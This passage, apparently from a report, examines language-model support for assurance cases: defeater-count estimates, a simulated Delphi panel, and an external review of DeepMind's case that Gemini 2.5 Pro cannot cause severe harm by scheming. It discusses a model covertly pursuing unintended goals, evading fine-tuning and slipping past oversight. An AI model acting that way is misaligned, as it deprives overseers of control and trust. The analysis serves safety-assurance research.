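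With two lists of defeaters, ChatGPT's list is the first catch and Gemini's is the second. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and have m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Bloomfield left out defeaters about security and about the assurance case itself. The two models had found about 40 of the remaining defeaters, out of an estimated total of about 70. For the top 20, which Bloomfield calls the "fat fish", the estimated total was about 30. Bloomfield describes the numbers as speculative and "not meaningful" and offers them only as a hint of how the method might work.

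The slides don't give the size of each list, but invented lists of 26 and 24 defeaters with 9 in common produce similar figures. Together they contain 26 + 24 − 9 = 41 different defeaters. The estimated total is 26 × 24 / 9, or about 69, so about 28 would still be missing.

This result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The estimate would rise to 104 if a stricter reader accepted only 6 of the 9 pairs, and fall to 52 if a more lenient reader accepted 12. Readers are likely to disagree, because many of Bloomfield's pairs were special cases rather than exact matches. The slides also list "lack of version control" as unique to ChatGPT and "configuration management" as unique to Gemini, though many engineers would treat them as the same concern.

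A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent. Bloomfield points out that the models share training data, so they will tend to find the same defeaters and miss the same ones.

Suppose that 69 of the possible doubts appear often in training data, and that ChatGPT finds each with probability 26/69 and Gemini with probability 24/69. If the models find doubts independently, they will have about 9 in common, and the formula will correctly return 69. Now suppose there are also 50 doubts that depend on unusual details of this particular system, and neither model ever finds them. The true total is now 119, but the lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 69, as it would be with 500 such doubts.

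The true total is therefore probably higher than the estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that capture-recapture breaks down in software inspection when the lists depend on each other. It also notes that the estimate is too low when some items are harder to find than others, and that the assumption needed to correct it can't be tested from the data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so replacing ChatGPT and Gemini with their 2026 successors might increase the correlation. The paper didn't test whether models miss the same defeaters, but shared training data could plausibly cause both problems.

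False defeaters have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that false items inflate the estimate because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If 8 defeaters in each example list were nonsense and none of them matched, the estimate for the genuine ones would be 18 × 16 / 9 = 32 instead of 69. Engineers should therefore remove the nonsense before calculating the estimate, and treat the result as a rough minimum. Even an exact total would show only how many defeaters are missing, not whether they include the one that matters.

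### Fifty experts played by one model

If nobody can be sure of finding every defeater, it helps to deal with the most consequential known ones first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues. The method requires a probability that each defeater would be upheld.

Barrett and colleagues obtained these probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. They had no human experts, so they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate all fifty. They assigned it forty roles, such as a macroeconomist and a technology futurist, and set a high temperature to make its answers more varied. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure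 was an average weighted toward the experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

To validate the panel, the researchers gave it 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each question had a definite yes or no answer and had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also tended to be less accurate when the fifty experts disagreed more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

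Calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster who knew that 40% of the questions would resolve to "yes" could answer 40% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without being able to tell which questions were more likely to resolve that way. Barrett and colleagues found that the panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which can help calibration while making the forecasts less informative.

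They then asked the panel about eight defeaters. The ranges are standard deviations over ten repetitions.

| Defeater | Probability of being upheld |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% ± 6% |
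| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| Nobody can see all the later enhancements to the model | 62% ± 7% |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

Seven of the eight are within 11 points of each other, and a single result often changed by 5 points when repeated. The panel distinguished scheming from the rest, but its ranking of the other seven is mostly noise.

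It is also unclear what these probabilities mean. A Metaculus question resolves to yes or no on a set date. The paper's statement "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is nearly certain to be true if one undisclosed attack is enough, and much less likely if most attacks have to stay undisclosed. Success on the forecasting questions doesn't show that the panel can assess a statement this ambiguous.

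The small standard deviations show that the procedure is reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over a single expert's guess. But agreement among the fifty experts is weak evidence that they are right, because they are all the same model. The procedure also encourages agreement by showing each expert the group's previous answers.

Even panels of different models contain less independent opinion than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the average correlation between the errors of nine model judges as 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

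effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. With the same correlation, fifty judges would be worth only about 2.5 independent votes. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini are probably more alike than nine different models, so they may be worth even less. Adding another forty roles would hardly help, but adding a few people who have investigated cyberattacks might. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing mixed panels.

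### How one weak claim lowers confidence in the rest

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how doubts about individual claims affect the whole argument. In their example, part of the cyber template claims that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day after that.

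Each claim needs a probability that it is true given its evidence, and another for the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. One more probability covers the assumption that the three claims together are enough. That makes seven components. If they are independent and all of them are necessary, their probabilities multiply. For 95% confidence overall, with the same probability p for each component:

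p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. A more cautious method, adding up the doubts, gives almost the same answer, since 0.05 / 7 is about 0.007. This bound holds even if the components aren't independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions.

When Barrett and colleagues tried less optimistic illustrative probabilities, between 0.6 and 0.9, the product fell to 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the cautious method gave a minimum confidence of zero. These figures cover only one fragment of the safety case.

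A low result doesn't necessarily mean the case is bad. Splitting a vague claim into several careful ones adds components, and under these rules every uncertain component lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a figure of 95% is accurate.

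Used that way, the arithmetic shows why the number of defeaters matters so little. Seven components at 99.3% confidence each give an overall confidence of about 95%. Twelve trivial doubts that each reduced overall confidence by a thousandth would lower it to about 94%, whereas a single doubt that cut one component to 50% would lower it to about 48%.

### Which defeater to resolve first

Barrett and colleagues propose a rule with three steps:

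1. Start with defeaters that attack a step in the reasoning, because they threaten the logic of the whole argument.
2. Next, take those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. Leaving them until later could waste work on parts that have to be redone.
3. Score the rest by probability, impact and effort, and start with the highest score.

The score is:

(probability of being upheld + impact) / effort

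Each term can have its own weight. Impact is how much overall confidence would rise if the developer refuted the defeater, and effort is a subjective rating from 0 to 1.

Their example compares two defeaters, again with hypothetical values. D1 is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks. D2 is that commercial pressure has stopped people from following shutdown procedures.

| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
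|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: undetected attacks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: pressure not to shut down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should investigate D1 first. But Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values are so small that they hardly affect the scores, and recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. With the current weights, a defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no impact would score 1.5 and rank above both defeaters.

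Multiplying probability by impact would fix this. D1 would then score 0.10, D2 about 0.02, and the harmless defeater zero.

Impact, as defined, is also poorly suited to finding decisive weaknesses. It measures the gain from refuting a defeater, but a regulator needs to know the loss if the defeater is upheld. All three claims in this fragment are necessary, so upholding either D1 or D2 would leave the seven-day claim without support. The score can help a team decide which to investigate first, but either could change the regulator's decision. The rule also can't rank a defeater that nobody has thought of.

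### Six reviewers and DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes what human reviewers found when they looked for such defeaters in Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. Six people each worked on the review about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, and had little contact with DeepMind.

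DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on) to cause severe harm. The second, based on test results, is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers found problems with the top claim before they reached either branch. DeepMind's paper never defines "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The claim also covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the paper argues only about harm from scheming.

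The case has no model of the system either. It is unclear whether the claim concerns Gemini alone or Gemini with the tools, memory, permissions and monitors it would have when deployed. The reviewers drew up a model with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's evaluations test only one, the language model itself. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

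They then looked for counterexamples to the first branch, which rests partly on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind infers from this claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. But two faulty software releases caused large losses without any stealth. In 2012, one at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with losses estimated in the billions of dollars.

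Knight Capital falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but CrowdStrike doesn't, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim as worded. DeepMind could reply that its oversight is stricter than CrowdStrike's, but it would have to support that by describing the oversight, which the reviewers say it hasn't done in any detail.

The printed list has twenty defeaters, and the reviewers mark ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. All ten attack claims at the lowest level of the argument. For example, the tests may be too hard, or an AI may act too fast for human oversight. DeepMind had been quite good at doubting its own evidence. Four of the ten new defeaters attack the top claim or the step that makes stealth and awareness necessary. The reviewers added most with these four, by questioning what the evidence was supposed to prove.

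The review has some limits as a benchmark. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, so nobody can say whether their findings would have changed a real decision. They judged the case by the standard that would apply if DeepMind had used it that way. They may also have missed things. When they revisited the notes from their first reading at the end, they found several significant points they had never developed, including that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing.

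Those notes also suggest that finding the main weaknesses took less than four person-months. Many of the later findings were already among the reviewers' initial doubts, at least when they pooled their notes, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had found more. Much of the remaining time went into developing the doubts and checking the evidence. A fair comparison with a model that produces a list in a minute would therefore include those first notes as well as the finished review.

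It is also unclear whether the benchmark is purely human work. The paper's statement on language models covers the manuscript in general terms and doesn't specify whether the reviewers used one to find problems.

### What a claim-by-claim prompt could reach

The CoDefeater prompt contained one claim at a time, and GPT-3.5 mostly missed doubts about unstated assumptions. The table lists predictions of how a capable model would do on DeepMind's case if its prompt also contained only one claim at a time.

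| Finding | What a reviewer has to see | Reachable from one claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | The top claim, then the rest of the paper to confirm it | Probably |
| CrowdStrike contradicts the claim about human oversight | That claim and some general knowledge | Probably |
| The case has no system model | The whole case, and what such a case normally contains | Only as a vague question |
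| The top claim is broader than the argument | The claim and the text together | No |
| Nine of eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern | Descriptions of all the tests | No |
| The cited papers don't support the required level of awareness | The cited papers | No |

The counterexample is the most encouraging entry because it attacks a central premise, and a model could find it using only the sentence and knowledge of the news. But the model would probably list it among many other doubts, and somebody would have to notice that it matters more than the rest.

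The last three findings depend on how parts of the case relate to each other or to its sources. A 2026 model could examine these relations if the prompt included the relevant parts and sources. A better procedure would check separately whether the top claim matches the argument, what is missing from the case, and whether the tests really differ from each other.

### Models against expert reviewers

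A literature search found no direct comparison between a model and expert reviewers on a frontier AI safety case. In the closest study of assurance cases, Yu and colleagues rated models' reviews but did not have experts review the same cases.

*PRISM* (2026) compares automated and human reviews in scientific peer review, separating critical flaws from minor ones. The most thorough automated reviewer, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, against 31% for human reviews. For minor flaws, the figures were 47% and 25%. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised were invalid, compared with at least 16.2% for another system. So a model can find more serious flaws than an individual human reviewer. But the pooled list contains only flaws that at least one human or automated reviewer raised, so these percentages don't account for flaws that all of them missed.

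*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) planted defects in small argument diagrams of three to ten elements. The model reviewer found nearly all of them but objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. It made more false objections when a diagram contained an exception, sometimes treating a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. This mistake is worrying in a tool that has to handle defeaters, because they are premises that block an argument. The planted defects included loops and missing fields, which an ordinary program can find, so the high recall doesn't show that the model would detect that an argument leaves "severe harm" undefined.

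### Planting flaws and revisiting failures

A conclusive test would need cases with known, decisive flaws. Software inspection has a good precedent, described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"*. Briand and colleagues took four requirements documents, put back between 15 and 29 defects that had occurred during the documents' development, and had professionals inspect the documents. Because the defects were real, they were probably more representative than invented ones.

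An experimenter could do the same with a company's unpublished assurance case, by restoring faults that its reviewers had caught in earlier drafts. A separate group of experts would decide in advance whether each fault, if upheld, would lead to refusal, a restriction or only a correction. The test should include faults like those in the DeepMind review, such as a top claim broader than its argument.

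Models and experts would then review the same case, along with an untouched version of a similar one. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Decisive flaws found, out of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms in the altered case | 3 | 12 |
| False alarms in the untouched case | 2 | 9 |

Reviewer A had twice Reviewer B's recall but missed both flaws that would have changed the decision. Reviewer B found both, but also raised so many false alarms that a busy engineer might have overlooked the two flaws. Asking each reviewer to name the three most serious problems would show whether B could distinguish the decisive flaws from the rest.

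Planted flaws can't cover problems that no expert has recognised. To test for those, researchers could give a model the assurance case for a system that later failed, and check whether the model finds the weakness that accident investigators eventually found. The Nimrod case would be a poor test, because a model has probably read about the crash and its causes. The failure would have to be unpublished, or more recent than the model's training data. The same restriction applies to the DeepMind case for any model trained after the review came out in April 2026.

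Such a test would also need cases for similar systems that haven't failed. Otherwise, a model that labelled every case fatally flawed would get a perfect score. A failure doesn't always mean the argument was wrong, since the developer may have openly accepted a small risk and been unlucky.

External reviews of AI developers' risk reports could eventually supply more material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to some non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. If developers gave a model the documents the reviewers saw before such a review came out, researchers could check whether the model raised the same objections and ranked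 them highest.

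## Effects on engineers' understanding, workload and cost

In all the proposed uses, an engineer makes the final decision, whether by correcting the model's draft, accepting or rejecting its defeaters, or deciding how to respond to its review. Safety therefore depends on how well the engineer and the model perform together, and even a good model can worsen their joint performance if the engineer relies on it when they shouldn't.

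By May 2025, researchers had hardly studied how using language models for assurance arguments affects engineers' understanding, workload and cost. Of the fourteen works in the NASA survey by Graydon and Lehman, eight described a study of whether the method works. These studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, compared its output with something a person had written, or compared different models and prompts. All three designs score the model's output without studying the engineers who have to use it.

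A hazard analysis of the tool itself can include the engineer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions. The controllers in its analysis include the language model, the automatic checks and the on-call engineer, and one of the hazards is that a report is emailed while validation errors are unresolved. This kind of analysis can identify where an engineer's lapse would matter, but the frequency of lapses still has to be measured.

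### Struggle and understanding

People struggle to write assurance cases, and Bloomfield argues that some of this struggle is useful because it forces them to understand the system and so helps them produce a good case. At other times the struggle only adds work, and they either produce a good case despite it or fail to produce one.

An engineer working on the drone's assurance argument might spend one afternoon working out whether "the mission as planned" includes detours, and learn that the battery margin depends on the answer. The engineer might spend another afternoon copying the battery monitor's serial number into six documents. A tool that did the copying would clearly help, but if it also settled the wording about detours, the company might have a better-looking argument without anyone there having thought about how detours affect the battery margin.

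This matters more if the case is supposed to demonstrate understanding. Bloomfield cites FP4 of the UK's nuclear safety assessment principles and describes safety cases as a way to show that understanding. On this view, a company that submits a flawless case it doesn't understand has failed to do what the regulator asked. A company that sees the case as just a document will want to automate as much of the writing as it can. A company that aims for understanding should first separate writing the document from the thinking behind it, and automate mainly the writing.

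In practice, editorial work is hard to separate from understanding the argument. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, the safety case for a painkiller pump gives two goals the same label, G3. A program could correct the label instantly, but a person correcting it by hand would have to look at both goals and might notice that the one about overdoses has no support.

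Bloomfield hypothesises that searching for defeaters builds understanding and that a model could be a colleague in the search. But after the experiment with ChatGPT and Gemini, Bloomfield warned that searching with a model can displace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive". Both points are one expert's judgement, and the slides report no test of anyone's understanding afterwards. The nearest measurement comes from other kinds of office work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

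### Testing the decision-maker

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. If a model can write the case, this no longer follows. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes assessing the understanding separately.

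Under the proposal, whoever decides on deployment writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose top claim is that this person understands enough to make the decision. Its four subclaims cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision rather than another. For each subclaim, the decision-maker must show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.

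A prediction question about the drone might be, "What happens if the battery monitor reads 10% too high?" A reading of 80 watt-hours would then mean a true charge of about 73. The subgoal on supply would be false, but the drone would still have more than the 60 it needs. Someone who understands the argument could add that the conclusion fails once the monitor reads a third too high, because the true charge is then only 60. Someone who has only read the diagram probably couldn't answer the question.

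The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager who doesn't know how the monitor works may rely on the engineers who do, provided the statement gives a reason for trusting them. If the decision depends on whether the demand figure includes detours, and the manager doesn't know, the manager has to resolve the question, find good grounds to defer to somebody else, or decline to decide.

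Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They used DeepMind's scheming case, discussed in the previous section, as a component. They were able to write such statements and devise tests for them, and doing so changed the system design and the safety argument. They haven't yet given the tests to decision-makers, so nobody knows whether those who score high would make better decisions.

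A language model could also write a convincing Personal Understanding Statement, which would recreate the original problem. Two of the proposed tests would make this harder. In one, the decision-maker defends the case without automated help, and in the other, they have to deal with a plausible automated output that contains a logical flaw. Both tests take time, and Barrett and colleagues name pressure to decide quickly as one reason scrutiny is declining.

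### Supervising a generated argument

Graydon and Lehman object to the common reasoning that automation must help because humans make mistakes. Supervising an argument is a different task from writing one, and they say we don't know how well people supervise. They list fourteen open questions about how automation affects the whole process, from system design to the total cost of certification. Several are about noticing things such as counterevidence or a quirk of the system that calls for a different kind of evidence.

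The drone example shows why supervision might be harder. An engineer who writes the argument by hand has to search the flight logs for ones that support the claim about demand, and may come across the flight that used 85 watt-hours. An engineer who supervises a generated argument starts with the logs the model cited. Those logs are all real and support the claim, so nothing in the argument would prompt the engineer to look for the bad flight.

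Human-factors researchers call this an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the aid's wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review which found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems leads to errors of commission. The same summary reports that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

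Parts of an assurance case meet that condition. An engineer can open the calibration record and compare the serial number in a minute. Checking that the argument has left nothing out is much harder and may take nearly as long as writing it. If the findings from other fields carry over, explanations attached to a generated argument should help engineers catch bad citations but could make them less likely to catch omissions. Assurance engineers might do better because their job is to be suspicious.

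Graydon and Lehman expect automation to make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to cut short. They have no results of their own, and present this expectation as a reason to run experiments on human performance.

### Typing and thinking

Of the fourteen works in the NASA survey, twelve cite better results as a reason to use language models, and six cite lower cost. Graydon and Lehman doubt that models can reduce the cost much, because the expensive part of an assurance case is gathering data and thinking, while a model mostly saves typing.

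Suppose an assurance case takes 100 days, with 20 spent on writing and formatting and 80 on deciding what to argue and whether the evidence supports it. These figures are invented, and Graydon and Lehman don't give a breakdown. A model that did all the writing instantly would save at most 20 days, or 5 if the engineers needed 15 days to check the draft. To save much more, the model would have to take over some of the decisions, which would create the risk to safety.

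Viger and colleagues report that the assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system took 91.9 days to develop without a language model, and they estimate that the system itself cost about $200 million. Even if all four developers worked on the case full time throughout, it took about one person-year. At an assumed $250,000 a year, that is a little over 0.1% of the system's cost. Halving that expense would not be worth missing even one serious weakness.

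The collider is an extreme comparison, though, because few systems cost as much. The team also worked from public documents and did not have to produce new test results. For a small company with no compliance staff, or an AI developer that has to rewrite its safety case as its models improve, a few months' work could be a serious obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that the usual methods of hazard analysis take too much time to fit easily into fast development of machine-learning products outside traditional safety-critical industries, and that support from language models would make the effort manageable. This is a position paper, so the saving is a prediction. Even a mediocre analysis may be an improvement if a team would otherwise do none.

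Graydon and Lehman say that a model is good enough only if it does at least as well as the relevant alternatives, and the printed checklist of defeaters is a cheap alternative. Engineers using a checklist must still work out how each question applies to a particular battery or radar, so it removes less of the effort that helps them understand the system. But a checklist can't be used to search 400 supporting documents for the one that contradicts a claim. The survey leaves open the empirical question of whether a model or a checklist helps more.

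### A first pass, then the model

To address the worry that engineers will think less, Viger presents AI-supported eliminative argumentation as a supplement to manual searches for defeaters. Engineers look for defeaters themselves and then ask the model what they missed. The practitioners who tried the tool liked this order, but their approval doesn't show whether they thought any harder.

Research outside assurance offers better evidence for having engineers look for defeaters before they see the model's. When people are asked to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which such functions reduced over-reliance. The engineers' own search has to be serious, but those who know that a model will produce nineteen defeaters per fragment may hurry through it. A tool could refuse to generate anything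 until the engineer had recorded some doubts, although the engineer could still enter meaningless ones.

This answer also removes most of the saving. If engineers do the whole search themselves and then review the model's list, the work takes longer than it did before. The model is then worth using only for the extra weaknesses it finds. That is a good reason, but a company that bought the tool to save money will be tempted to skip the engineers' own search.

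### A bow-tie for one task

Viger also argues for weighing risks and benefits task by task, and presents a framework for doing so based on bow-tie diagrams. In safety engineering, a bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides that make the event less likely or less harmful. Viger's framework uses the idea to document and analyse what a language model contributes to an assurance task, including the benefits.

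One suitable task for a language model is change impact assessment, which means finding the parts of an assurance case that an update affects. Viger, Murphy and colleagues, in *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, describe manual assessment as expensive and error-prone because cases are large and need maintenance throughout a system's life. When a model is used, an engineer supplies background and describes the update, the model lists the affected elements with reasons, and the engineer changes the argument by hand.

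Suppose the drone gets a heavier camera. The mission plan specifies the payload, so it has to change. The claim that the mission uses at most 60 watt-hours is now in doubt, and the energy logs behind it are out of date because they come from flights with the lighter camera. Viger names two risks for this task, that the model omits an important element or that it lists irrelevant ones. The other entries in this bow-tie are illustrative:

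| Cause | Barrier beforehand | Unwanted event | Barrier afterwards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label on the energy logs doesn't mention the camera | Record each flight's payload in the case | The model omits the energy logs | The engineer makes a separate list first, then follows every arrow from the changed elements | Old logs support a false claim, and the drone runs out of charge |
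| The engineer describes the update too vaguely | State the change in weight and what stays the same | The model lists the battery monitor, which hasn't changed | The engineer reads the model's reason and rejects it | Wasted time |

The benefits Viger lists are speed, the wide range of updates a model could handle, and its use of each element's meaning. Engineers also don't have to formalise the case or maintain links between related elements.

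The errors in the two rows differ greatly in severity. An irrelevant element wastes a few minutes, as a bad defeater does. An omitted one can leave a false claim unchallenged, and the engineer will see no sign of the omission in the model's list. The argument that a model's mistakes only create false doubt therefore applies to defeaters but not to this task, which is a good reason to assess each task separately. The risk of omissions also makes the engineer's own list the most important barrier in the table, although a busy team would probably skip it first.

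The diagram records which barriers a team is relying on, but doesn't show that they work. In Viger's preliminary evaluation, models were effective at identifying the elements affected by tightly constrained updates, such as replacing every instance of one template with another or making typographical corrections. The heavier camera is a less constrained update, and the evaluation of a wider range of updates was still under way in May 2025.
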